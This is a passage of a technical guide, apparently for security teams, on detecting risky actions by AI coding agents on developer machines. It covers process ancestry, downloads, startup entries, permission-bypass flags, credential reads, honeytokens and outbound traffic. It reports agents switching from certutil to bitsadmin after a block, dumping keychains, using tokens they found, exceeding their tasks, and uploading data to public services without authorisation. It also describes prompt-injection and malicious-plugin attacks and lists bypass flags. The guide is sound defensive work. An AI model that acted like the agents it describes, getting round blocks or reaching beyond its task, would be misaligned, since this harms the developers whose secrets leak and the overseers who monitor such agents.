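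Sophos doesn't say how many machines are behind these percentages. The smallest total that fits 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1% is 73, with counts of 41, 21 and 3. Sophos' separate breakdown of its credential rules fits a total of 47. The true totals could be larger, but if these are right, the "Disrupt" share represents three machines.

The study also doesn't report what share of the hits were harmless. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the shift in what its rules catch is not large yet. The individual cases are therefore more useful than the percentages for writing rules.

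### A download retried with another tool

The clearest of these cases is Codex's blocked Python download from the first section. Sophos recorded these attempts:

| Time | What Codex tried |
|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download with `certutil` |
| 06:47:36 | The same download with `certutil`, saved under a different path |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with `certutil` |
| 06:57:47 | The same download with `bitsadmin` |

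Switching tools after a block no longer points to a human attacker, because a language model also reads the error and tries something else. The switch still shows that something is reacting to the block, but not whether it is a person or an agent, or whether the purpose is harmful. The download address is better evidence of the purpose, and in this case it was the real Python site.

The retry also shows that blocking one program does little to help. Separate rules stopped `certutil` and `bitsadmin`. With only the `certutil` rule, the agent would probably have downloaded its file with `bitsadmin` three seconds later. A detection for this behaviour should cover any use of a system tool to fetch a file from the web, and list the programs that can do it.

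Agents' persistence also weakens the common technique of waiting for several detections before raising an alert. Elastic (2026) uses this technique in *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*. Every five minutes, the rule checks the last nine minutes of events and collects the alerts from each agent's descendant processes. If two or more different detections share an agent ancestor, it raises a critical alert. Elastic's earlier version forwarded each alert individually.

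The threshold removes many isolated false alarms, but it probably would not have removed this one. The last attempts were three seconds apart, so if Elastic's product had raised different alerts for `certutil` and `bitsadmin`, the rule would have counted two detections under one agent and raised its most serious alert about a Python installer. Detections of different steps of an attack, such as a download and a startup entry, are better evidence than detections of two attempts at the same step.

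### Depth and order of the chain

A long chain of interpreters can mean that someone is hiding code in layers, but ordinary development also produces long chains, like the test run in the first section's example tree. An alert with a fixed limit of three interpreters would fire on every such run. Griggs found that the same prompt can produce different chains on different machines.

A team can compare a command's process chain with earlier runs of the same command in the same project. If `npm test` has always ended in Node.js and one day ends in a shell that starts a download tool, the change is worth investigating. This requires some history for each project, and a newly installed package can change the chain for harmless reasons.

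The program at the end of the chain is only sometimes informative. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* detects AI tools that start compilers or packaging tools. That may be unusual on a web designer's laptop, but it happens every time a C programmer has an AI tool build their code.

The order of events is often more useful than the depth of the process chain. Running a script and then downloading a file is ordinary, but an agent that downloads a file and then runs it has executed code from outside the project. If the downloaded program then adds itself to a startup folder, few development tasks require that sequence. To detect it, the monitoring system has to record which files each agent session downloaded.

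### Encoded and generated code

Encoding turns code or data into a string that people can't read at a glance. Base64, the most familiar form, uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. Attackers use it to hide code, but programs also use it to pass text with special characters through a command line intact.

The self-installing hook command that Elastic sends to its Linux workstations decodes a base64 script and runs it. In Sophos' browser case, PowerShell also decoded base64, but used the result only as data. A search for base64 would flag both. A rule that requires an interpreter to run the decoded text as code would flag only Elastic's hook, and the team would have to exempt that script by its hash. Sophos was right to catch the browser command with a credential rule.

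The same pattern appeared in a real attack on March 24, 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) confirms that attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. SentinelOne reports that on one customer's Mac, Claude Code installed a malicious version during normal work, with permission prompts switched off. The process tree below the agent included zsh, bash, Node.js, `uv` (a Python package installer), `ssh` and Python.

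Little in that list separates the attack from a routine update. SentinelOne's detection depended on one command, in which Python decoded a base64 string and executed the result. The company, a vendor describing its own success, says it stopped the activity in under 44 seconds, before the data-stealing code could run. Its claim that it blocked the payload "before it could run" is too strong, because its own process record shows Python already starting the payload's first step.

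In this case the agent updated a package, as a developer might have done, and the package contained the attack. The agent had no bad instructions. FutureSearch, whose engineer got the Python package index to quarantine LiteLLM, recorded a similar infection through Cursor. The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.8 at 10:52, and six minutes later Cursor ran a tool that pulled it in as a dependency. A list of known bad packages is unlikely to help that quickly, but a rule about decoded code can work before anyone has identified the package as bad.

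Unusual formatting is weaker evidence than it used to be, as Sophos found with its old PowerShell rule. Google Cloud's service for hosted agents also has detectors that use a machine-learning model to evaluate the content of Bash and Python scripts. These detectors don't rely on formatting alone, but a deployment script and a script that steals data can contain many of the same commands.

Agents also put generated code in files, where command-line rules can't match it. In one of Sophos' cases, Cursor ran a PowerShell script from the user's temporary folder, with a long random identifier in its name. The process record contained the script's path but not its text. Windows can log the text of PowerShell scripts as they run, so a team that relies on rules about encoded code should collect that log too.

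### Downloads that run immediately

Many projects publish an installation command that downloads a script and pipes it straight into a shell. This is convenient, but nobody reads the script before it runs, and no copy may remain on disk. An attacker who controls the download address, or persuades an agent to use a different one, can run any code under the developer's account. Sysdig describes piping content to a shell as a common route for prompt injection, and its tool for agents can flag the pattern.

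Elastic searches its hook logs for commands that contain `curl` together with a pipe to `sh` or `bash`. The hook records the command as a single piece of text, which makes the search easy. The operating system records it as several processes:

```
coding agent
└─ bash         command line contains the whole download-and-run command
   ├─ curl      fetches the script
   └─ sh        runs whatever curl sends it
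```

The command line for `sh` contains only the program's name, so a rule that checks each process alone won't flag it. The rule has to check the command line of the parent `bash`, or detect a shell with no script that started at the same moment as a sibling process running a download tool.

Elastic offers its search as a way to find commands worth reviewing. It covers one download program and two shells, and it misses downloads that the agent saves and runs later. To catch those, the monitoring system has to match the file a download tool wrote with the file a later process runs.

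One of Elastic's shorter cases shows why the match matters. Claude Code, running with a permission-bypass flag, fetched an unsigned program over unencrypted HTTP. It then tried to remove the mark that makes macOS run a security check when a user opens a file from the internet. It also tried to sign the program with a signature that doesn't identify any developer, and probed `~/.zshenv`, a file that the zsh shell reads every time it starts.

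Developers sometimes remove the mark from programs they have built, and re-signing has legitimate uses too. An unencrypted download makes the combination much worse, because anyone on the network path could have replaced the file. Elastic does not say what the user had asked for, so the case could be clumsy troubleshooting or an attack, and an analyst should see it in either case.

### Temporary folders and startup locations

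Malware often runs from temporary folders because any user can write there. Agents use them for the same reason, as Cursor did with its PowerShell script. On the Mac with the tunnel, a Python script in `/tmp` contacted an analytics service and triggered one of Elastic's alerts. Elastic concluded from the script's requests that it was probably fetching data rather than sending it out.

In another, more suspicious case from Elastic, descendant processes of Claude Code placed JavaScript files in `/tmp` and ran them repeatedly. The processes were Python and `osascript`, a Mac program that runs AppleScript and JavaScript. Apple had signed both programs, so a rule that trusts signed programs would have ignored the activity, even though the signature covers only the interpreter and not the script it runs.

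When a script runs from a temporary folder, it is worth checking where the script came from. If the agent wrote it a second before it ran, it is probably part of the task. If a download tool put it there, the risk depends partly on the address it was downloaded from. A script with no recorded writer is harder to judge, and the monitoring may have missed the event that created it.

Writing to a startup location is much stronger evidence, because few coding tasks require it. The operating system or a shell automatically runs what it finds in these locations, which include the Windows startup folder, the LaunchAgents folder on a Mac, and user services on Linux. A change there outlasts the agent's session, and the program it starts later will usually have no agent among its ancestor processes.

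Sophos blocked Cursor when a PowerShell script tried to put a file named `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs` in the Windows startup folder. The name suggests that the developer wanted an application called EZConvert to open at login, but Sophos did not have the file's contents, so it could not confirm this. The block was still reasonable because a hidden startup entry could run for months, and a developer who wants the entry can approve it in a minute.

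According to SentinelOne, a later stage of the LiteLLM payload installed a Linux user service called `sysmon`, a name that resembles a legitimate monitoring tool. The service waited five minutes before using the network and then contacted its server every 50 minutes. A rule that links events within a nine-minute window could easily miss the connection between the installation and the later contacts, so writing the service file should itself raise an alert.

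### Permission-bypass flags

Most of these signals appear after the agent has acted. A permission-bypass flag appears on the command line when the agent starts, and Hernández and Lo Prete point out that an alert can therefore arrive before the agent does anything. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026) covers five agents. These are some of the flags it matches:

| Agent | Flags |
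|---|---|
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` |
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, `--full-auto`, `--yolo` |
| Gemini CLI | `--yolo`, `-y` |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | `--allow-all-tools`, `--allow-all-paths`, `--autopilot` |

The rule requires both a flag and the matching agent. If it checked only the flag, `-y` would also match the many installers that use it to mean "yes to everything".

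Elastic rates the alert as medium severity and tags the rule as noisy. Developers use these flags to save time, and automated jobs may need them because nobody is there to answer a prompt. A developer who always uses such a flag will trigger an alert at every launch. But Hernández and Lo Prete warn that someone else could add the flag through a changed shell alias, build configuration or environment variable.

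The flag was set in the LiteLLM case, Elastic's unsigned-program case and one of Sophos' credential cases, so nobody had to approve the commands. These cases don't show that the flag makes an attack more likely, because the vendors chose them for being alarming and don't report how many harmless sessions used it. It makes sense to record the flag for the whole session and raise the severity of anything suspicious that follows. Where company policy forbids the flag, it also makes sense to alert at launch.

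A command-line rule will miss a permission mode that the user changes after launch or sets in a configuration file. Claude Code logs permission mode changes, so a team that collects this log can detect some of what the rule misses.

### A rule that combines ancestry, action and location

The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos study, suggests that teams reduce noise from execution rules by filtering on the agent's parent process, its workspace or temporary folder, or the reputation of the download address. Any one of these alone exempts too much. Ignoring every process descended from Claude Code would have hidden the LiteLLM payload, and ignoring `/tmp` would have hidden the JavaScript files, so the rule below combines the filters.

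```
RULE: agent ran untrusted code

FOR each process start or file write E:

  ANCESTRY
    agent = nearest ancestor of E on the list of coding agents
    IF there is no such agent: STOP

  ACTION
    decoded    = E is an interpreter whose command line
                 decodes text and runs it as code
    downloaded = E runs code that a descendant of agent fetched
                 in the past hour, from an unapproved address
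    wrote      = E creates or changes a file

  LOCATION
    place = "startup"  if the file is in a startup location
            "project"  if it is in the session's project folder
            "other"    if it is elsewhere, or the code has no file

  DECISION
    IF wrote AND place is "startup":        ALERT, high
    ELSE IF decoded:                        ALERT, high
    ELSE IF downloaded:
        IF place is "other" OR agent has a permission-bypass flag:

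ALERT, high
        ELSE:                               ALERT, medium
    ELSE:                                   record E as context
```

The list of approved addresses would include the package registries the company uses and the download sites of common tools. The agent's hooks or the sensor can supply the project folder. For example, Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields for the agent's name and the session's working directory. The one-hour limit is a starting point that a team should adjust based on its own records.

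Suppose that a developer asks the agent to update a web shop's packages and count the failing tests:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Bash starts `npm install`, which fetches packages from the company's registry | Context only: the address is approved |
| Bash starts `npm test`, which starts `sh` and then Node.js | Context only: the chain is long, but no decoded or unapproved code runs |
| The agent writes a short script, `/tmp/count.py` | Context only: `/tmp` is not a startup location |
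| Bash starts Python, which runs `/tmp/count.py` | Context only: the agent wrote the script and did not download it |

The suspicious example resembles Elastic's unsigned-program case, with a startup entry added. The developer has started the agent with a permission-bypass flag:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Bash starts `curl`, which saves a program from an unknown address as `/tmp/helper` | Context only: nothing has run yet |
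| Bash starts `/tmp/helper` | High alert: downloaded code, outside the project |
| `/tmp/helper` writes a file in the LaunchAgents folder | High alert: startup location |

Both sessions run something from `/tmp` through a shell. The rule separates them by where the file came from, which neither the process name nor the folder shows. The team should group the two high alerts under the agent's process so that the analyst receives one case that includes the download.

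The check on downloads would have let the malicious LiteLLM package through, because it came from the normal Python registry, which is on the approved list. The rule would still have caught the Python command that decoded the payload. An attacker could avoid that check too by leaving the code in the package unencoded, at least until the code changed a startup location.

The rule would also have missed the prompt-injection attack that Zheng and colleagues staged, assuming the C project's address was approved. The agent sent out the list of user accounts with a plain command that did not decode anything, run a downloaded program or change a startup location. Detecting the attack requires rules about which files the agent's processes read and where they send data.

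## Detecting access to secrets

A rule about secret files needs a list of those files and a sensor that records when a program opens one. Both are difficult on developers' machines. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, examined 6,943 machines that the Shai-Hulud 2 attack had compromised through malicious software packages. It found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine, and at least 3,760 still worked when it first checked. GitGuardian says about 59% of the machines were CI runners, so the average for laptops may differ.

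| Location | Examples | What can record a read |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | `.env` files, keys written into code | The agent's read hook, the text of shell commands, file-open events |
| Developer's key files | `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.kube/config` | The same |
| Browser stores | Saved passwords, session cookies | File-open events and, in some Windows EDR products, a signal when a program decrypts the data |
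| Operating system's credential store | macOS keychain, Windows Credential Manager | Command lines of the tools that query it |
| Environment variables | Tokens inherited from the developer's shell | The command text, if the agent prints them |
| Agents' own folders | Login tokens, MCP settings, prompt histories, logs of tool output | File-open events |

The agents' folders can hold copies of secrets from the other locations. If an agent prints a key, for example, it may end up in the agent's log. GitGuardian's scanner now searches prompt histories and tool-output logs for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints*, which carries the company's announcement.

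File-open events are the most useful source in the table, but many setups don't collect them. Macs provide them through Endpoint Security. On Linux, Elastic's rule for AI tools receives only file-creation events from Elastic's sensor. Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* fills part of the gap by using the kernel's audit system to record when cloud, Kubernetes and Docker credential files are opened. On Windows, an administrator can turn on auditing for chosen files.

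### An agent reading the project's own secrets

Elastic found that agents read `.env` files constantly, because projects keep their connection settings there. An alert on every such read would therefore be useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users, including one whose Codex agent opened a `.env` file with its built-in read tool, without asking first, while exploring a project to fix a test.

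The harm usually comes from what the agent does after it reads a secret. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and push it to GitLab. It printed the project's `.env` file and also came across a key written directly into the code. It got full marks for the task, but the code it pushed still contained a key. The leaked key was apparently the one in the code, so a rule about `.env` would have flagged the wrong file. Scanning the commit for keys would have caught the mistake.

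Agents also use keys they find. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran coding agents on small repositories with the agents' permission prompts off. In all five runs of one set of tests, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model used an access token it had found in the repository. When the repository contained a page of rules for agents, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, though a filter had to block one attempt with an administrator's token. Five runs are too few to show that the rules made the difference.

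A read inside the project is therefore best kept as context. It becomes important if the same session later pushes code or contacts a service the project doesn't normally use.

### An agent reading secrets outside the project

Fewer coding tasks require a browser's password file or another project's cloud key, so these reads deserve more attention, although they also happen without an attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 harmless tasks with chances to overstep, such as reading SSH keys or deleting a backup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. These figures include deletions and configuration changes, so they don't show how often agents read secrets. The gap still suggests keeping a separate baseline for each agent.

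Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is a ready-made rule for this case. It raises a high-severity alert when an AI tool opens, creates or changes one of a list of files, including browser password databases, keychain files and any file called `credentials`. The rule has three gaps:

- It matches the AI tool's own process name. If the agent starts a shell that runs `cat` on the file, the process that opens it is `cat`, and the rule doesn't fire. It would also miss Gemini CLI when that runs under the name of Node.js.
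- Its description mentions private SSH keys, but the query doesn't include their file names. It does include `known_hosts`, which lists servers and normally holds no secret.
- On Linux it can't fire on a read at all, because of the missing events.

A team can fix the first two by matching any descendant of the agent and adding the key names. The query also omits `.env`, which is sensible because agents read it often.

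Sophos' customers provide some evidence of which secrets agents reach for. Its June 2026 study divides the blocking hits from credential rules as follows:

| Rule | Share | Activity that Sophos describes |
|---|---|---|
| Creds_3b | 42.6% | Decrypting browser credentials with the Windows Data Protection API |
| Creds_6a | 36.2% | Credential access by Python programs |
| Creds_2e | 12.8% | None given |
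| Creds_2d | 8.5% | Credential access by Python programs |

If the total is the 47 machines estimated in the previous section, these shares stand for 20, 17, 6 and 4 of them.

Sophos' main example of the largest group is the browser-automation case from the first section. The add-on, GStack, passed the encrypted data to PowerShell for decryption, so PowerShell didn't need to open the browser's files. A rule that detects PowerShell reading those files would have missed this, but Sophos caught it because its rule triggers on the decryption.

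Malicious add-ons follow nearly the same steps. In *How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats*, Chandran and Kavitha describe a skill that posed as an approval workflow on a customer's machine. The agent ran commands without asking, and the skill's scripts decrypted saved passwords from two browsers within 15 minutes. Every program in the chain was legitimate and signed, so an analyst has to look at the skill itself. A company could review the skills it wants to use, exempt their scripts by hash and keep blocking the rest.

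Chandran and Kavitha also publish detection queries. The first looks only for renamed or modified browser files, so it would not match a script that just read the password database.

In another Sophos case, Claude Code closed the running browser processes and then ran a Python script, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, that accessed browser data. The script's name suggests that someone wanted to recover a WordPress password. The agent also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the entries in Windows Credential Manager without their passwords, although Sophos describes it as dumping the stored credentials. These actions together were still worth investigating, especially because the agent was running with a permission-bypass flag.

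### Requests to the macOS keychain

The macOS keychain is an encrypted store for passwords and tokens. Programs often query it with Apple's `security` command, so the process record can show whether an agent asked for one entry or all of them.

On the Mac with the tunnel, Elastic recorded a request for the entry `Claude Code-credentials`, which printed the token Claude Code uses to log in. This is documented behaviour, though it looks alarming. A team can exempt it, provided the exemption also requires Claude Code to be an ancestor process, since malware could request the same entry.

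*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes an agent that needed one token and dumped the whole keychain into a temporary file to get it. Fishbein writes that this exposed every stored secret, but the command as printed would list only the entries' names and attributes. macOS includes the secrets only if the caller adds another option. The analyst should check the full command line before asking the developer to replace every password.

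An agent in a Cursor session requested a decrypted dump and filtered the output for login tokens to MCP servers and Linear, a service for tracking software projects. The filter suggests that the agent was looking for only a few tokens, but the dump would have decrypted far more. Elastic reports that endpoint software blocked the attempt.

Blocking full dumps is reasonable because an agent with a legitimate need can request a single entry. A request for another program's entry is harder to judge, so it should raise an alert that lets the analyst compare the request with the agent's task.

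Rules that monitor files and keychains miss secrets taken from memory. Fishbein describes Cursor starting a PowerShell script that saved a copy of a process's memory, probably while debugging. Existing rules against memory dumps should apply to agents without exemption.

### Other programs reading the agent's credentials

Infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords, cookies and tokens, now also target agents' folders. Rubín, in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, found several that copy files belonging to Claude, Cursor, Codex and other tools. These files may include login tokens, keys for MCP servers and conversations that describe the company's code. Many infostealers download their list of target folders from the attacker, who may need to add only one line to target another agent. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) reports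 an infostealer with a module dedicated to eight AI and developer tools.

In this case another process steals from the agent, so a rule limited to the agent's descendants will miss the theft. The rule has to cover any process that reads the agent's folder, such as `~/.claude/` or `~/.codex/`. The usual readers are the agent and its child processes, its updater, and backup or security software. A team can list these and alert on anything else. Leaving out the child processes could cause false alerts. On the Mac with the tunnel, `cat` wrote to Claude Code's memory file, and Elastic thought the agent might have been updating its own notes.

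This rule won't catch malware that gets the agent to read the secrets, as in the s1ngularity attack. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, says the malicious install script started the agent with flags that bypass permissions. A package installer rarely has a reason to start a coding agent, so it is worth alerting whenever one does.

### Setting a threshold for reads

Some teams will want to alert on the number of credential files an agent reads. Elastic suggests that if a machine normally shows about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the working repository deserve a look. These numbers are an example, not measurements from Elastic's own machines.

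The simplest way to test the threshold is a Poisson model, which assumes that reads occur independently and at a steady rate. Four reads in an eight-hour day give an average of λ = 0.5 per hour, and the chance of exactly *n* reads in an hour is:

P(*n*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*n* ÷ *n*!

The chance of seven or more reads in an hour is then about one in a million, and twenty reads in an hour would practically never happen. A company with 1,100 machines has 176,000 machine-hours in a month of 20 working days, so a threshold of seven would produce a false alert about once every six months.

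Real agents read in bursts. A request to tidy up configuration may open two dozen files in a minute, and the next few days' requests may open hardly any. Suppose an agent reads three credential files a day on 19 days and 23 within one hour on the twentieth:

(19 × 3 + 23) ÷ 20 = 4 reads per day

Each machine's daily count still averages 4, but every machine now passes the threshold of twenty once a month. On 1,100 machines, that makes 55 alerts each working day. A Poisson model requires the variance of the counts to equal their mean, but the variance here is 19, so the model does not fit. A team can compare the variance and mean in its own records before it trusts a threshold.

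Counting only reads outside the repository, as Elastic does, would exclude some of these bursts, such as those in a large project with a `.env` file for each service. But a threshold of twenty would still miss many thefts, since an intruder may need only one cloud key.

A baseline for each machine and each path handles both problems better. For every sensitive file, the team counts the days in the past month on which an agent on that machine read it:

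| Read | Days with a read in the past 30 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` on a deployment engineer's machine | 14 | Record it |
| `~/.aws/credentials` on a web designer's machine | 0 | Alert on the first read |
| Several different files outside the project within an hour | 0 for each | High-severity alert |
| `.env` in the session's project | Any | Record it |

Counting days prevents one burst of activity from distorting the baseline. A new machine has no history, so the team can use the baseline from similar machines for the first few weeks. If an intruder was already active during the baseline month, the baseline will include the theft as normal activity.

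Elastic's published query can miscount reads of secret files. It counts every event with a matching path, so an edit to a `.env` file counts as a read, and one read may count twice if the hooks log it both before and after it happens. It also misses variants such as `.env.local`.

### Decoy credentials

A honeytoken is a decoy credential that raises an alert when someone tries to use it. A typical one is a key to a real but unused Amazon cloud account, placed in `~/.aws/credentials`. Amazon logs any attempt to use the key. *Honeypots for AI Agents* reports that alerts from Canarytokens, a service that creates such decoys, arrive some minutes after the attempt. Snare, a newer tool for catching agents, can alert sooner because it hooks into the step where local software looks up the key.

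Honeytokens work without file-open events. According to GitGuardian, malware often checks automatically which stolen keys are valid. Checking a honeytoken triggers an alert. By then the malware has probably copied the real keys too, so the alert mainly helps the team revoke them quickly.

The number of decoys matters if the thief tries only one key. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detection with *m* real keys and *k* decoys that the thief can't tell apart:

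P(detect) = *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With five real keys, one decoy and β = 0, the chance of detection is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. Five decoys raise it to 50%. The formula doesn't fit malware that tests every key well, because the malware will trigger even a single decoy. Nor does it fit an agent looking for a particular service's key well, because the agent won't choose at random.

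An agent may search the home folder and print a decoy key without setting off an alert if the decoy responds only to use. But legitimate agents sometimes use the keys they find. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key for a web service, but the agent used a decoy key it found on a debugging page instead and lost its access. Dhuri's agent used a found token in five runs out of five, so it would presumably have used a decoy too. The claim in *Honeypots for AI Agents* that decoys have a false-positive rate near zero therefore looks too optimistic for machines with coding agents.

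Placing decoys outside project folders should reduce these false alarms. A decoy server in the agent's MCP settings is a poor choice, because the agent may connect to it at the start of every session. Wherever the decoys are, an analyst should check the agent's log before concluding that there is an intruder. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as cutting off the client for 15 minutes.

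Decoys also do little to protect real keys nearby. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacking agent found a real key and took the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. A later test compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

| Version | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the service cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 | 0 |
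| Real key removed | 0 | 0 |
| Real key replaced with a decoy | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft, and the decoy helped detect attempts. The tests used small models attacking one artificial service, so the exact rates may not apply to a developer's laptop.

### Supplying secrets at run time

A stolen key is most useful when it works from anywhere and doesn't expire soon. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses the term "ambient bearer secrets" for keys that any program on the machine, including the agent, can read and that work from any computer. It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which needed credentials. About 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens that a service can revoke.

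The alternative is to issue a credential when a command needs it:

1. The developer signs in through the company's login service.
2. When a command needs access, a helper program requests a token for one service, such as the test database, that expires within an hour.
3. The helper gives the token only to that command's process. It doesn't write the token to a file or put it in the developer's shell.
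4. The token expires, and a copy in a log or transcript stops working.

The third step matters because agents inherit whatever is in the shell's environment. Dhuri accidentally left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment. One run printed all four, although no agent used another company's key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping keys out of the model's text by placing a vault between the model and the service.

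Token expiry limits the damage from an unnoticed theft. The login company Okta examined a collection of infostealer data released in August 2026 and found 1,843 tokens that had not expired by the day of release. With shorter lifetimes, many of them would have.

An agent running under the developer's account can still call the helper and receive a token, so for production systems the helper should require the developer's approval for each request. Encrypted storage tied to the user's account has a similar weakness, and it may also fail. One user report in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes credentials being silently saved to a plain-text file when the keyring failed.

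Moving from keys in files to tokens from an issuing service takes time, since developers have to replace every script that reads a key from a file. Long-lived production keys are the best place to start, with honeytokens as a stopgap for the rest. The service can also log the user, time and access granted for each request on a server that the agent can't edit. A request for a production token during work on unit tests is much easier to spot in that log than a read of a key file among hundreds of other file reads.

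## Detecting suspicious outbound traffic

Stealing a key usually involves a network connection, but a coding agent also makes one at almost every step of its ordinary work. The agent sends each command's output back to its model, so when it reads a key file, the contents normally reach the model's provider within seconds. A rule that alerted on any connection made after an agent read a secret would fire on nearly every read.

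### An agent's normal traffic

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* alerts when an AI tool on a Mac first connects to a domain outside a long list of exceptions. The list is a rough map of what Elastic considers normal:

| Kind of destination | Examples from Elastic's list | Program that usually connects |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | `anthropic.com`, `openai.com` | The agent |
| Package registries | `npmjs.org`, `pypi.org` | npm, pip and other installers |
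| Code hosts | `github.com`, `gitlab.com` | git |
| Documentation and file delivery | `arxiv.org`, `jsdelivr.net` | The agent, or `curl` under a shell |
| Tool servers | `mcp.linear.app`, `mcp.notion.com` | The agent |
| Usage and error reporting | `sentry.io`, `segment.io` | The agent or the editor |

The last column is not part of the rule, which exempts each domain for every AI tool it covers.

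The list needs regular maintenance. Elastic named no MCP servers in version 5 but added those of Linear, Notion and Slack in version 7. Wildcards need checking too, because a pattern with no dot before the company's name also exempts unrelated domains with the same ending.

Like Elastic's rule for sensitive files, this rule matches the names of AI tools, plus a few package runners such as `npx`, so it misses a `curl` that the agent starts through a shell. A team can instead match every descendant process of the agent, but the rule will then also cover installers, tests and the developer's unfinished programs, all of which connect to new destinations.

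### What the sensors record

A workstation sensor usually records which process opened a connection, the destination and the time. The process record may also include a command line with the full web address. HTTPS encrypts the content, so most sensors can't distinguish an uploaded key from a search query. The size of the transfer doesn't help much either, since a key is often smaller than the data a program sends to set up an encrypted connection.

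| Sensor | What it records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Program, address and port; it can also block | Often no domain name, and one cloud address may serve thousands of sites |
| DNS log | The domain a machine looked up | Nothing about the data sent, and no record of connections made without a lookup |
| Proxy | Domain, time and volume; with decryption, the content too | Sees only traffic sent through it, and some programs reject the certificate that decryption requires |
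| eBPF on Linux | Connections by process; in tools such as AgentSight, also text before encryption | Reading the text requires support for each agent's encryption library |

On Windows, Sysmon can also log DNS queries with the process that made them, if an administrator enables this. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) suggests combining these queries with process starts in a rule such as "a process looked up a model provider and then started a shell", but did not test such a rule. The paper also notes that containers, virtual machines and WSL (the Linux environment within Windows) hide agents from a sensor on the host.

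Coverage also differs between operating systems within one product. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* has only a placeholder for Linux DNS events, so teams with Linux workstations should test their domain rules on those machines before relying on them.

The agent's own log can't replace a network sensor, because it leaves out the hosts that the agent's scripts contact. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process. Its general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, and the rate could be higher on a developer's everyday machine, which is messier than a fresh environment.

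Encrypted traffic does reveal some patterns. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, shows bursts near the start of each step an agent takes. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a system that identified the agent behind a traffic trace with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 is perfect). Such methods could help find unapproved agents, but they don't reveal whether a particular upload contained a key.

There is little research to guide the choice of sensor. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, found only one paper on controlling outbound traffic, and that paper tested messages between agents in simulated attacks. For most teams, a sensible start is to record connections and DNS lookups along with the process that made them. Teams that need to know what was sent can add a decrypting proxy.

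### Data leaving through a permitted service

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, show why an approved destination proves little. In their example, an agent does three things:

1. It uploads a harmless status report to `api.github.com`.
2. It copies a company's confidential inventory over the report.
3. It runs the same upload command again.

The process, destination and command line are identical in steps 1 and 3. Only the file's contents have changed.

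Elastic's exceptions include `github.com`, `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, where an intruder can open an account as easily as a developer can. Attackers already use such services. Elastic Security Labs reports that in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the channel for controlling the attack ran on public services. Hernández and Lo Prete describe SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI API, a destination that a reputation check would have approved.

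A public upload can also deserve an alert when nobody is trying to steal data. Bühler and colleagues recount two such cases, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the right data on its machine but, without authorisation, posted it to a public paste site to get a web address it could cite. In the other, agents were supposed to use only local files but couldn't read each other's, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service.

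Judging the program and the destination together helps identify suspicious traffic. An agent contacting its own model API is normal, but a script in a temporary folder contacting the same API is worth investigating, unless the developer is building an AI product. A November 2026 rule listed on detection.fyi applies this idea to Amazon's cloud. It flags programs or scripts that run from temporary or user-writable folders and then connect to its identity and secrets management services.

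### Ranking the signals

| Signal | Priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A secret read, then an upload to an unrelated destination | High | Few coding tasks need both |
| A reverse tunnel | High unless approved | It exposes the machine whatever the intent |
| Credentials sent in a request | High for a temporary or unknown address, otherwise context | Logging in to a known service is routine |
| A new destination for the agent and its descendants | Context | Looking things up takes agents to new sites |

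Monitoring tools usually detect passwords in a request from the command line, because the request is encrypted. If the agent keeps the password in a file or environment variable, the sensor may record nothing unusual. If the password does appear on the command line, the EDR system stores a copy that anyone with search access to the process records can read. The developer should then change the password, even if the request was legitimate.

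### Reverse tunnels

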